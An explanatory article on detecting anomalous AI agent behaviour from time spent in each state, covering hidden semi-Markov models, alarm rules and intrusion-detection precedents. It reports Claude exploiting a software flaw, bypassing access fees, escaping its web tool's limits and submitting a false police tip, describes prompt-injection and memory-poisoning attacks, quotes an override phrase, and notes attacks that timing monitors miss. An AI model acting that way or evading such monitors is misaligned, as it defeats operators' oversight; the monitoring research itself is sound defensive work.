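# Detecting anomalous AI agent behaviour from time spent in each state

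## What does it mean to monitor how long an agent stays in each state?

Dwell-time monitoring detects unusual behaviour by measuring how long each phase of an activity lasts. For an AI agent, the monitor records when the agent enters and leaves a phase, such as reading files or waiting for approval, and compares the time spent with what is normal for that phase. An agent can go through its usual phases in the usual order and still spend ten times as long as normal in one of them. The main statistical tool is the hidden semi-Markov model, which gives each phase its own distribution of durations. Few researchers have tested this model on AI agents, and much of the evidence for it comes from older fields such as network intrusion detection.

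### Agents, harnesses and traces

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The agent's large language model produces text but cannot open a file or issue a payment by itself. The software around the model, called the harness, does these things. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. An agent's timings also depend on both, so a new harness that runs tools in parallel will change them even if the model stays the same.

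The model and the harness work in a loop, which *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) breaks into steps. The agent receives the developer's instructions, a list of tools and a user's request. The model may then write a "thought" about what to do next. It generates a tool call with parameters, such as the path of a file to read. The harness runs the tool and adds the output to the text the model works from, and the loop starts again with the next thought.

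A trace is a time-stamped record of what an agent does in one session. Many uses of traces need only the content and order of events, but measuring how long the agent stays in each state also requires the time stamps. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for logging, describes data that a monitor could use. It names operations such as "chat", "retrieval" and "execute_tool", and represents each as a span, a period with a start and an end.

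A state is a phase of activity, and some of these operations could serve as states directly. Other states have no entry in the log. The draft's list of operations includes none for planning or for waiting on a human, and Wang and colleagues note that some cloud-based models give no access to their thoughts. A monitor then has to infer the state from what the log does contain, which is why the models in this field are called "hidden".

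### A support agent and a broken kettle

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer its customers. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her 80 dollars back. The agent reads the order record and the refund policy, plans what to do, and calls a payment tool that puts the refund in a queue. It waits for an employee to approve the refund, then writes a reply. The employee is the operator, the human who controls or supervises the system. This case loosely follows an example in Anthropic's guide, where an agent handling a refund must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 dollars and send a confirmation.

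Here are two traces of such a session, with invented timings.

| State | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 4 s | 41 s |
| Planning | 6 s | 7 s |
| Calling a tool | 2 s | 2 s |
| Waiting for approval | 50 s | 3 s |
| Writing a reply | 8 s | 8 s |
| Whole session | 70 s | 61 s |

The dwell time is the time between entering a state and leaving it. Trace B has a long dwell time at the start, perhaps because the agent went through other customers' records or because the file server was slow. It has a very short one before the reply, perhaps because the employee clicked "approve" without looking or because someone else was sitting at the employee's desk. These dwell times are hard to spot from the total length, since trace B is the shorter of the two traces.

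A monitor that receives only the order of states cannot distinguish trace A from trace B, however much training data it has. Both traces give it the same input, the sequence read, plan, call, wait, reply, so it computes the same result for each and must raise an alarm on both or on neither.

This argument has two limits. First, it depends on how finely the log divides the activity. If every file the agent opens is a separate event, the long stay in trace B may become a string of twenty "read" events, and then the order alone reveals it. Second, a monitor may also have the content of the trace. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses the inputs and outputs of each tool, along with the order of calls, to find abnormal agent behaviour. A check of that kind could detect that the agent had opened the wrong customer's file, however long it took. Dwell times therefore add the most where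 content is missing or confidential, or where each action looks proper on its own.

### Seconds, steps and tokens

Waiting is naturally measured in seconds, because the model writes nothing and calls nothing while the refund sits in the queue. Only elapsed time shows whether the employee took 50 seconds or 3. But a busy server or an employee at lunch also lengthens the wait, and neither reflects the agent's behaviour.

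Normal durations can vary widely. Anthropic measured turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, was over 45 minutes in early January 2026, some sixty times the median. These figures cannot serve as a baseline for the refund agent, because a turn contains many states and coding differs from customer support. But they suggest that a long stay is weak evidence of an anomaly until one knows how long normal stays can last.

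Users of Claude Code already react informally to how long the agent takes. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions by humans, and attributed 17% to Claude being "slow, hanging, or excessive". Most of these were presumably nuisances, and a dwell-time alarm measured in seconds will often flag similar cases.

A step is one pass through the agent's loop. Counting steps keeps a slow server's delays out of the measurement and exposes an agent that keeps repeating itself. *TrajAD* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in agents' trajectories, lists infinite loops among the common faults, along with redundant actions that are individually plausible but wasteful together. However, a step count doesn't show how long each step takes or how much the agent does in it. An approval counts as one step whether it takes three seconds or three hours, and a single step can read one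 line or a whole customer database.

Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. The input token count shows how much the model read, and the output token count shows how much it wrote, for instance while planning. OpenTelemetry has a field for each. Token counts don't measure how long an approval or a slow tool takes. They also change when the shop switches to a wordier model, even if the agent does the same things for customers.

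Seconds, steps and tokens are most informative together. In trace B, the agent spent 41 seconds reading. If it took two steps and read 3,000 tokens, about what an order record and a refund policy might contain, the likely cause is slow storage. If it took 25 steps and read 60,000 tokens, it opened far more than it needed to deal with a broken kettle. Collecting all three measures is feasible, since the sample configurations in Anthropic's guide track turns, tool calls and total tokens, and measure latency separately.

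### What the monitor is meant to catch

An unusual dwell time can have several kinds of cause, which call for different responses. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes six classes of actor around an agent, from its developer to the environment it reads from, and calls any defence unsound if it assumes that all six are honest. For dwell times, separating four cases is enough.

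An outsider can take over the agent without access to the system by injecting instructions into text the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Wang and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability that let attackers steal sensitive data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email without a click from the victim. Chu traces such attacks to one flaw, which is that agents treat what their tools return as authoritative, although the outside environment is their least trustworthy source of instructions.

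In the running example, the customer's complaint might come with an attachment containing hidden instructions to collect other customers' addresses and include them in the reply. Collecting them takes time, so the result could look like trace B. But if the hidden instructions only change which bank account receives the refund, every state may last as long as usual. Chu also describes attacks that plant text in an agent's long-term memory in one session and cause harm in another, weeks later. A monitor that scores each session separately would never analyse both parts of such an attack together.

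An agent can also misbehave when nobody has attacked it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, or used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one false submission. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, as assigned, when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site as if it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later, and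 then found the tip marked as spam in the site's records.

Fortune reports that Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. This is moderately encouraging for detection by dwell time, because an agent that keeps trying after a refusal should spend more steps calling tools than one that gives up. Dwell times are less likely to reveal a case like the police form, since submitting a form takes one step and very little time.

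When someone steals an employee's account, the agent may still be working exactly as designed. An outsider with the employee's password can approve refunds or direct the agent to issue them. The timing of approvals and instructions from the account might reveal the outsider, since someone new to the screens could be slower than the employee, and a script much faster. The relevant comparison is with that employee's own history.

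The employee can also be the problem. A careless employee approves refunds without reading them, as the 3-second wait in trace B might indicate. A malicious employee who approves a friend's false claim is harder to catch by timing, because the monitor's baseline comes from that employee's own habits and they can approve the claim at their usual pace.

A very short approval wait, or none at all, can be part of a reasonable way of supervising an agent, not just a sign of carelessness. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% by about 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5% of turns to around 9%. Experienced users had apparently moved from approving each action to stepping in when something went wrong. These users were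 programmers supervising a coding agent, and a shop's refund desk may work differently.

### Baselines and alarms

One of the two broad ways to detect anomalous behaviour is to match traces against known attacks, for example by flagging every attachment that contains the phrase "ignore your previous instructions". Such rules are easy to understand and tend to be reliable for the attacks they describe, but an attacker can evade this one by rewording the phrase. Liu and colleagues argue that comprehensive rules for agents take extensive manual work and still leave gaps.

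The alternative is anomaly detection. The monitor first learns a baseline, a model of normal behaviour, from traces of ordinary sessions, then measures how far each new trace departs from it. This can detect attacks nobody has seen before, but it can also flag harmless sessions and miss harmful ones. A loyal customer with forty past orders may keep the agent reading for 41 seconds, while the swapped bank account goes through at normal speed.

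Baselines also go out of date. In the Claude Code figures, most percentiles of turn duration stayed fairly stable between October 2025 and January 2026, but the 99.9th rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. A limit on long stays would be set in this extreme tail. A monitor with its limit at October's 99.9th percentile would have flagged one turn in a thousand at first and more than that by January, even if nothing had gone wrong.

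An anomaly score measures how poorly a trace fits the baseline. A simple score for a long stay is the negative base-10 logarithm of the share of normal stays that last at least as long. If one in a thousand normal reading stays lasts 41 seconds or more, a 41-second stay scores −log₁₀(0.001) = 3. A stay of median length scores only about 0.3, because half of normal stays last at least that long. For a suspiciously short approval wait, the score uses the share of normal waits that are at least as short. The threshold is the score at which the monitor raises an alarm, so with a threshold of 2.5 the 41-second stay would trigger one.

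Three rates describe how well the monitor works. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 sessions, of which 20 are bad. The monitor raises an alarm on 15 of the bad sessions and 49 of the 980 normal ones. The detection rate is the share of bad sessions that raise an alarm, which is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal sessions that raise an alarm, which is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that come from bad sessions, which is only 15 out of 64, or about 23%.

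A higher threshold would remove some of the 49 false alarms but might also remove some of the 15 real ones. Precision also depends on how many sessions are bad, which the shop does not control, and real attacks are likely to be much rarer than one session in fifty.

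## How does a model of dwell times work, and when does it raise an alarm?

A monitor can score a dwell time by counting past stays if the log records every state and there are thousands of normal stays to compare against. It needs a statistical model if it has to infer the states or score a stay longer than any in its records. One such model, the hidden semi-Markov model (HSMM), is easiest to understand as an extension of two simpler models, the Markov chain and the hidden Markov model (HMM).

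### From the Markov chain to the HMM

A Markov chain moves between states in steps of equal length. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, and that the probability of each move stays the same however much time has passed (Salfner, 2006, *Modeling Event-driven Time Series with Generalized Hidden Semi-Markov Models*). With one-second steps, a refund agent that is reading files might have a 0.875 chance of still reading a second later and a 0.125 chance of planning instead.

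An HMM adds observations, which are all the monitor receives. At each step, the current state determines the probability of each possible observation. Suppose the log shows either disk activity or silence in each second. Disk activity appears in 90% of seconds when the agent is reading and, because of background processes, in 10% of seconds when it is planning. One silent second is weak evidence that the agent has stopped reading.

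The likelihood of a trace is the probability that the model would produce its observations. Computing it directly means adding up every possible sequence of states, and five states over 70 seconds allow about 8 × 10⁴⁸ sequences. The forward algorithm gets the same answer by working through the trace one second at a time. For each state j and second t it computes α(j, t), the probability of all the observations so far together with being in state j now:

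α(j, t) = [Σ over i of α(i, t − 1) × a(i, j)] × b(j, oₜ)

Here a(i, j) is the chance of moving from state i to state j, and b(j, oₜ) is the chance that state j produces the observation at second t. Suppose that a second ago α was 0.06 for reading and 0.02 for planning. The agent stays in reading with probability 0.875 and moves from planning to reading with probability 0.05. If the log now shows disk activity, which reading produces with probability 0.9, α for reading becomes (0.06 × 0.875 + 0.02 × 0.05) × 0.9, or about 0.048. Adding up α over all states at the last second gives the likelihood of the trace. With five states, the calculation takes about 25 terms for each second of the trace, or 1,750 in total.

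### Why an HMM gets dwell times wrong

An HMM has no setting for how long a state lasts. It has only the chance a that the state continues for another step. To last exactly d steps, a stay must continue d − 1 times and then end, so

P(d) = aᵈ⁻¹(1 − a)

This is the geometric distribution. *Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Fully Functional Time Series* (Hoover, Kashlak and Heo, 2026) points out two awkward properties. The most likely dwell time is always a single step, because each extra step multiplies the probability by a, which is less than 1. The chance of leaving at each step is also always 1 − a, whether the agent has been reading for one second or for an hour, because a stay reaches step d with probability aᵈ⁻¹, and dividing P(d) by that leaves 1 − a.

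Suppose the agent nearly always reads one order and one policy, so the shop's records show that reading lasts 8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A geometric distribution has mean 1/(1 − a), so a mean of 8 seconds requires a = 0.875, but the standard deviation is then about 7.5 seconds. A discretised normal distribution fits better. Its probability of d seconds is the area under the normal curve between d − 0.5 and d + 0.5. The exit chance in the table is the probability that a stay ends in a given second if it has lasted until then.

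| Dwell time | Geometric probability | Geometric exit chance | Normal probability | Normal exit chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 4 s | 0.084 | 0.125 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 8 s | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.197 | 0.33 |
| 12 s | 0.029 | 0.125 | 0.028 | 0.69 |
| 14 s or more | 0.18 | 0.125 | 0.003 | 0.81 (at 14 s) |

Under the geometric model, one second is the most likely duration for a read, and more than one read in six lasts 14 seconds or longer. A 14-second read has a logarithmic anomaly score of 0.75 under the geometric model and 2.53 under the normal model, so only the normal model's score exceeds a threshold of 2.5.

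The geometric model is even worse at flagging unusually short stays. The shortest possible stay is one step, which the model gives a probability of one over the mean. The mean here is eight steps, so a short stay can score at most log₁₀(8), about 0.9. Using shorter steps does not help, because with steps of a tenth of a second the model still gives a probability of about 12% to reads of one second or less.

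The same flaw affects which states the model infers. Hoover and colleagues report that an HMM applied to overnight brain recordings of children switched between "awake" and "asleep" considerably more often than a sleep technician's labels did. An earlier paper had attributed this to the geometric dwell times. An HMM of an agent could likewise switch too often between reading and planning, and each false switch would create false short stays.

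### Giving each state its own durations

An HSMM gives each state a full distribution of dwell times instead of a single chance of staying in that state at each step. *Hidden semi-Markov models* (Yu, 2010), a review of some three hundred papers, traces the idea to Ferguson's 1980 work on speech recognition. In the most popular version, the process enters a state, draws a duration from that state's distribution, produces one observation per step for that long, and then moves to a different state.

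An HSMM needs transition probabilities, a duration distribution for each state, and the same observation probabilities as an HMM. The transition probabilities apply only when a stay ends, so a state never transitions to itself. If an HMM stays in planning with probability 0.8, moves to a tool call with probability 0.15 and returns to reading with probability 0.05, the corresponding HSMM moves from planning to a tool call with probability 0.75 and to reading with probability 0.25.

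This version assumes that the length of one stay affects neither the next state nor the length of the next stay. That is doubtful for an agent, because a long order history takes longer to read and probably longer to think about. Yu describes more general models without this assumption, but they have more parameters and need more computation.

The forward algorithm now has to consider when each stay began. It uses two quantities:

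F(j, t) = Σ over d of E(j, t − d) × Pⱼ(d) × u(j, t, d)

E(j, t) = Σ over i ≠ j of F(i, t) × a(i, j)

F(j, t) is the joint probability of the observations up to second t and a stay in state j that ends at second t. E(j, t) is the joint probability of the same observations and a stay in state j that begins at second t + 1. E(j, 0) is therefore the probability that a session begins in state j.

For example, F(planning, 14) covers the case where planning ends at second 14. If planning lasted six seconds, it began right after second 8. E(planning, 8) is the probability of the first eight observations followed by a switch into planning. P(6) is the probability that planning lasts six seconds. u(planning, 14, 6) is the probability that planning would produce the observations in seconds 9 to 14, calculated as the product of six observation probabilities. The algorithm multiplies these three terms,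 does the same for every other possible duration, and adds the results. The second equation then distributes that total among the states that could come next.

A model of dwell times needs more computation than an HMM because it looks back over every possible duration instead of one second. For N states and a longest duration of D steps, Yu gives the computation per step as proportional to N² + ND + ND² for the direct method. Reusing the products from the previous second reduces this to N² + ND, compared with N² for an HMM. With five states and stays of up to a minute, that is 325 operations per second of trace instead of 25. If an approval can take an hour, the number rises to about 18,000.

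This computation is fast on modern computers. Suherlan, Porcu and Maruotti (2026), in *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, ran the recursion over 10,000 observations, with durations of up to 640 steps, in half a second on one processor core. With durations of up to 50 steps, a round of training took two to three times as long as for an HMM.

An HSMM can also be computed by rewriting it as a larger HMM, as Hoover and colleagues do. They split "reading" into substates, one for each second spent reading. From each substate, the process either leaves "reading", with the exit probability for that second, or moves to the next substate. The normal distribution above would give exit probabilities of 0.0005 in the first second and 0.33 in the eighth. The dwell-time distribution is exact up to the number of substates and geometric after that. This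 method suits a live monitor because it can update the probabilities every second without going back over the trace.

Both methods assume equal time steps, but an agent's log records events at irregular moments. Salfner compares three ways to handle this. The first divides time into slots, which is simple, but several events may fall into one slot, and a long wait becomes a long chain of "silence" symbols. A refund agent, for example, has two-second tool calls and approvals that may take hours, so one slot length will not suit both. The second adds symbols for short, medium and long delays, which avoids the chains but records the timing less precisely. Salfner prefers the third, which builds continuous time into the model.

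### Choosing the duration distributions

A free-form distribution has a separate probability for every possible dwell time, while a parametric one uses a formula with one or two adjustable numbers. For five states and dwell times of up to 60 steps, the free-form version has 295 duration parameters, a Poisson distribution has 5, and a negative binomial, which allows more spread than a Poisson, has 10.

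The free-form version can fit any shape, given enough data. In Suherlan and colleagues' simulation with overlapping states, it estimated the average dwell times almost as well as a Poisson model of the correct form, but it recovered the shape of the distributions much less well. Its average distance from the true distributions was 0.168, compared with 0.036 for the Poisson model, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The shape matters more than the average for an alarm, because the tails determine which stays look abnormal. In an experiment with human operators, HSMMs also needed more training data than HMMs.

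A duration formula of the wrong shape can be worse than no duration model. Suherlan and colleagues fitted models to daily air pollution data from around Milan for 2016 to 2022 and tested them on later years. On the later data, the HSMM's log-likelihood was 239 points higher than the HMM's with negative binomial durations, but more than 3,000 points lower with Poisson durations. A Poisson distribution ties the spread to the mean, and the lengths of pollution episodes varied far more than that allows.

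The reading stays have the opposite problem, because they vary too little for a Poisson distribution that starts at one second. With a mean of 8, that distribution has a standard deviation of 2.6. Hoover and colleagues also let the minimum vary. A minimum of 4 seconds plus a Poisson number averaging 4 gives the right mean and spread, but it makes any read shorter than 4 seconds impossible. Under the discretised normal, about one read in 80 is that short. A single such read would give the trace a likelihood of zero or make the model assign those seconds to another state. Free-form distributions have the same problem with any duration missing from the training data, so a monitor should reserve a little probability for those durations.

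The probability assigned to a very long stay depends almost entirely on the choice of formula. For the 41-second read in trace B, the geometric model gives a tail probability of about 0.005 and the discretised normal gives about 10⁻⁵⁹. The second figure would raise an alarm, which might be false, but it is not a realistic estimate of the chance of a slow file server. One compromise, which Hoover and colleagues support, is to use a free-form distribution for common durations and a geometric tail for longer ones.

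### Stays that have not ended

A live monitor usually has to score a stay before it ends. After 8 seconds of reading, the data show only that the stay will last at least 8 seconds, so the monitor should use the survivor probability, P(D ≥ 8), which is about 0.60 for the discretised normal. Using the probability of exactly 8 seconds, 0.197, would treat the stay as if it had already ended.

In the forward recursion, Suherlan and colleagues use the survivor probability for the last stay in a trace and the ordinary duration probability for all earlier ones. An alarm can update the survivor probability each second while a stay is in progress. Under the discretised normal, this probability falls to 0.040 when a read reaches 12 seconds, 0.012 at 13 and 0.003 at 14, where the score passes 2.5. Under the geometric model, a read has to reach 45 seconds to pass the same threshold, so trace B's 41-second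 read would not raise an alarm.

Only long stays can trigger an alarm before they end. The monitor can flag a three-second approval only after the employee clicks, and by then the refund may already have been sent. To act on a short stay in time, the harness would have to hold the refund until the monitor has scored the stay.

The first stay can be incomplete too if someone switches the monitor on while the agent is already waiting for approval. Yu notes that most published models assume the first state begins with the first observation. A monitor that makes this assumption will underestimate the wait and may miss a long one.

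### Three ways to turn poor fit into an alarm

The most direct rule, and the one used so far, is a tail test on each stay. *Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes* (Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues, 2021) doubles the smaller of the two tail probabilities because the test looks in both directions, which has the same effect as raising the threshold by 0.3. It also takes the probabilities from the scores of the training data, not from the fitted model, since no fitted model matches reality exactly. This is sensible, but a thousand normal stays are too few to show that something happens less than once in a thousand. Sessions with more stays also have more chances of a false alarm.

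A second rule averages the log-likelihood over a window, such as the last 20 reading stays, and compares the average with those of normal windows. It can detect when the stays as a group fit the model poorly, even if no single stay stands out. The rule should again flag unusually high values as well as unusually low ones. A script that replays the same recorded session might read for exactly 8 seconds every time. Since 8 seconds is the most likely duration, this gives the highest possible average log-likelihood. A monitor that checks only for low values would miss it, although the chance of 20 normal reads in a row lasting exactly 8 seconds is about 10⁻¹⁴.

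The third rule keeps a running sum. After each stay of d seconds, it adds the logarithm of Q(d)/P(d), where P is the baseline distribution and Q is the distribution expected under the kind of change the monitor is meant to detect. If the sum falls below zero, the rule resets it to zero. Suppose Q has a mean of 10 seconds and the same spread as the baseline. Each stay then adds about 0.5 × (d − 9), so a 10-second read adds 0.5 and an 8-second read subtracts 0.5.

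This table shows how the rules respond to three changes in the reading stays. The threshold is 2.5 for the scores of single stays and window averages, and 5 for the running sum.

| Change | Tail test | Average over 20 stays | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stay of 14 s | Alarm at once | No alarm | No alarm; adds 2.5 |
| Stays 2 s longer on average | Alarm after about 25 stays | Borderline when the window is full | Alarm after about 10 stays |
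| Every stay exactly 8 s | No alarm | Alarm when the window is full | No alarm |

The running sum finds the small shift fastest and would also raise fewer false alarms, about one in 900 normal reads compared with about one in 340 for the tail test for long stays. Its advantage comes from adding up evidence over many stays. Without the resets, a sum over shifted stays would have the wrong sign 31% of the time after one stay, but only about 2% of the time after 16. *Detectability of Subtle Anomalies in Dynamical Systems via Log-Likelihood Ratio* (2026) studies this relationship between the number of measurements and the probability that the cumulative score has the right sign.

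A running sum works best against the change it was built for. The one above would never react if reads became shorter, or if an employee's approvals gradually sped up from 50 seconds to 20, so a monitor would need separate sums for those changes. Running sums can also help find one bad agent among many. *Searching for a Hidden Markov Anomaly over Multiple Processes* (2025) keeps a sum for each process and stops when the highest exceeds the second highest by a set margin. Its proof that this is close to optimal assumes that the probabilities of the hidden states are known, and they rarely would be for a real agent.

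When the states are hidden, the total log-likelihood of a trace is a poor measure of dwell times because it contains one duration term per stay but one observation term per second. A 14-second read lowers the total by about 4 points compared with a typical read. If every state predicts disk activity or silence with 90% accuracy, ordinary variation in the observations moves the total by about 5.5 points over a 70-second trace, which is enough to hide the effect of the long read. A monitor should therefore infer the states first and then score the durations separately.

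Inferring the states can also hide an anomaly. If an agent really plans for only one second between two reads, an HSMM may assign that second to reading, because such short planning is very unlikely under the baseline. In simulations, Hoover and colleagues found that dwell-time estimates became much less accurate as the states' observations became more similar, and they suggest that the model assigns short visits to neighbouring states. Logs that name the state directly, as OpenTelemetry's "execute_tool" does, avoid this problem.

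### Timed automata and point processes

A timed automaton is a diagram of states in which each transition has a time guard, a range of permitted delays. In *Anomaly Detection in a Digital Video Broadcasting System Using Timed Automata*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2017) learned one from 280 normal sequences of encryption messages in a television system. The automaton rejects a sequence if an event comes in the wrong order or outside its guard. In one case it rejected a message that arrived after 275 time units, when the only permitted delay was zero.

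In tests on two sets of 29 sequences, with one anomaly in each set, the method found both anomalies. It also rejected between none and six of the 28 normal sequences in a set, depending on how finely the times were rounded. Two anomalies are far too few to estimate a detection rate. The method is attractive because an engineer can read and correct the guards. But a guard of 3 to 13 seconds for reading would treat a 14-second read the same as a 41-second one, and it would not count a series of 12-second reads as cumulative evidence of an anomaly. The method also has no hidden states, so it needs a log that names each event clearly.

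Point-process models drop the states and describe when events occur. At each moment, the model predicts the rate of new events from everything so far. Shchur and colleagues train a neural network to estimate this rate, then rescale time so that the gaps between normal events average one unit. Their test sums the squares of the rescaled gaps and divides by the total rescaled time. The result is close to 2 for normal sequences, near 1 if the events are evenly spaced, and much higher if one gap dominates.

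They tested it on server logs from Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop, after deliberately causing network faults. They measured how often each test rated a faulty sequence as more anomalous than a normal one, where guessing would score 50%. No test was best for every fault. When 1% of network packets were corrupted, the squared-gap test scored 95.5% and log-likelihood scored 75.9%. For delays in the shop's front end, they scored 97.6% and 90.9%, but an older test of event times scored 99.3%.

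These logs resemble an agent's tool calls more closely than air pollution or brain recordings do, but the faults were technical failures, not attacks or misbehaviour. A point process is a reasonable choice when the log has time stamps and no clear phases. An HSMM has the advantage of showing which phase went on too long, which helps whoever investigates the alarm.

### Testing whether durations are geometric

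If the true durations are geometric, an HSMM adds parameters and computing time but no information. Hoover and colleagues confirmed this on simulated data, where an HSMM restricted to geometric durations reproduced the HMM exactly. When they allowed negative binomial durations instead, the model still estimated the average dwell times well. But when the states were hard to tell apart, its estimates of the extra parameter ranged from about 16 to 10¹¹, although the true value was 1.

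When the log names the states, you can quickly check whether dwell times are geometric by comparing their standard deviation with their mean. The two are nearly equal for a geometric distribution with a mean of several steps. For the reading stays they are 2 and 8 seconds, so the geometric model is clearly wrong. A more detailed check estimates the chance of leaving the state in each second. Out of 1,000 normal reads, about 988 would reach the fourth second and 28 of those (3%) would end in it. About 599 would reach the eighth second and 197 of those (33%) would end in it. If durations were geometric, the chance would be 12.5% in both seconds.

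Mingione, Lagona and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Risk Assessment via Nonhomogeneous Hidden Semi-Markov Models with Penalized Vector Auto-Regression*, turn this into a formal test that also works for hidden states. They model the exit chance qₖ(d) of state k after d steps as

g(qₖ(d)) = β₀ₖ + β₁ₖ × d

where g is a function that keeps the probability between 0 and 1. If β₁ₖ is zero, the exit chance is constant and the durations are geometric. If the data reject zero, the time already spent in the state carries information. The test can miss an exit chance that rises and then falls by about the same amount, since a straight line through it may be flat.

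Another approach is to fit both models and compare their likelihoods on new data. In smartphone recordings of people walking, standing and lying down, Suherlan and colleagues found that an HMM's log-likelihood was 1,316 points higher than that of a model that ignored the order of the observations. An HSMM with negative binomial durations added another 135 points but was no better at recognising the activities. Andersson, Koski and colleagues (2026), in *Two-resolution state modelling of intermittent online gambling activity*, used an HSMM to divide gamblers' active days into four patterns, and an ordinary HMM reproduced the main contrast. Neither group was trying to detect unusual durations. Their results suggest that an HMM is often good enough to identify states, even where it would be a poor basis for a dwell-time alarm.

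Durations can also look non-geometric because the transition probabilities change over time. In the Milan data, an HMM whose transition probabilities changed from month to month predicted the later years slightly better than the best HSMM, so some of the apparent effect of duration was probably due to the seasons.

Approval waits could produce the same illusion. Suppose half of them occur by day, when an employee has a 5% chance of responding in any given second, and half at night, when the chance is 0.1%. Wait times within each group are geometric. Across both groups, the chance that a wait ends in the next second starts at about 2.6% and falls to 0.1% after a few minutes, because nearly all the waits still open by then are night-time ones. An HSMM fitted to the mixture would treat a ten-minute wait at noon as fairly normal. Mingione and colleagues' equation can include outside conditions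 that change over time, and adding the hour of the day would let the monitor flag that wait.

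## What has timing added to intrusion detection?

Intrusion detection is the search for signs that someone has broken into a computer system or is misusing it. A host-based monitor records what programs do on one machine, and a network-based monitor records the traffic between machines. Researchers have run intrusion detection experiments for decades, and many report high detection rates for models that include timing. Very few have also run the same monitor on the same data without timing, which is necessary to show that timing was responsible.

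### Monitors that use only the order of events

A program opens files and sends data over a network by making requests to the operating system, known as system calls. A list of system calls therefore resembles a list of an agent's tool calls, although a program can make thousands of system calls per second. *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) compared four ways of modelling such lists, using traces that recorded the order of the calls but not their times.

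The simplest method, stide, stores every run of six consecutive system calls that occurs in normal traces. It counts how many of the last 20 runs in a new trace are missing from the store, and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. The second method, a variant of stide, also counts runs that are very rare in normal traces. The third learns rules that predict the last call of a run from the earlier ones. The fourth is an HMM with roughly one state for each kind of system call the program uses, usually 40. It flags a call that the model could have produced only through an unlikely transition or output.

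The nine data sets came from eight Unix programs, including a print program, a mail server and the program that logs users in. The mail server supplied 44.5 million calls. Some attacks were buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for to make it run the attacker's code. Others used programs altered to include a hidden back door, or tied up all of a machine's memory or network connections.

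At the thresholds that Warrender and colleagues judged good, stide and the HMM each detected an average of 96.9% of intrusions across the data sets. Each missed only two traces, both of a tampered login program. The rules detected 95.3%. The HMM was the most accurate method on average, but training it on the largest data set took about two months, while each of the other methods took a few hours. False-alarm rates differed more between programs than between methods. Warrender and colleagues concluded that the choice of data to monitor matters more than the choice of model.

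Their false-alarm rates are per decision, not per session. A typical trace has about a thousand calls, so a rate of one in a thousand would mean roughly one false alarm per trace. At a rate of one in 100,000, about 1% of traces would contain a false alarm.

Although the traces had no times, one result bears on dwell times measured in steps. The print program alternates between reading and writing until it reaches the end of the document, so a longer document produces more repetitions. At first the HMM used most of its states to model the number of repetitions, which made it less likely to recognise the attack. It improved when the researchers gave it one read state and one write state in a loop, leaving the other states free for the rest of the trace. An HSMM could treat the whole loop as a single state with a broad duration distribution. But the number of steps spent in the loop didn't help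 reveal the attack here, because it depended on the document, not the attacker.

The same was true of repeated calls. If normal traces contain a call once, three times or four times in a row, stide flags a trace that contains it twice in a row, while an HMM will probably accept it. In these data, such alarms were always false. The loyal customer with forty past orders could cause a similar false alarm in a monitor that counts an agent's reads.

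### Adding the time between system calls

A monitor that checks only the order of calls misses an attack that makes the usual calls in the usual order. To catch such attacks, Jones and Li (2001), in *Temporal Signatures for Intrusion Detection*, built a monitor that stores each run of six calls and also the mean and standard deviation of the time between consecutive calls. The monitor has no hidden states, so it measures the time between calls, not the time spent in a state.

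Many of these intervals vary little. In one run, the interval after a call that looks up a file's details averaged 23.7 microseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The monitor's limit was 2.33 standard deviations, so it would flag an interval 8% longer than average. The interval after opening a file varied much more, with a standard deviation of 13 microseconds around a mean of 94. Jones and Li attribute most such variation to disks and other devices with moving parts.

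Their method removes samples with an unusual interval, then ignores any interval whose standard deviation is too large relative to its mean. If fewer than 85% of the samples for a run remain, it stops using that run's timing. It also counts only the time the program spends executing, not time spent asleep or waiting for the processor. A busy machine should therefore cause few false alarms.

Jones and Li attacked four programs: a file server, a mail server, a web proxy and a small search engine. The table gives the share of samples with normal timing, first in the data used to build the baseline and then during the attack. The last two columns show how many runs an order-only method failed to recognise.

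| Program | Normal timing, baseline | Normal timing, attack | Unknown runs, normal use | Unknown runs, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File server | 93.4% | 82.7% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Mail server | 93.9% | 84.7% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Web proxy | 91.5% | 71.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Search engine | 94.8% | 92.7% | not reported | not reported |

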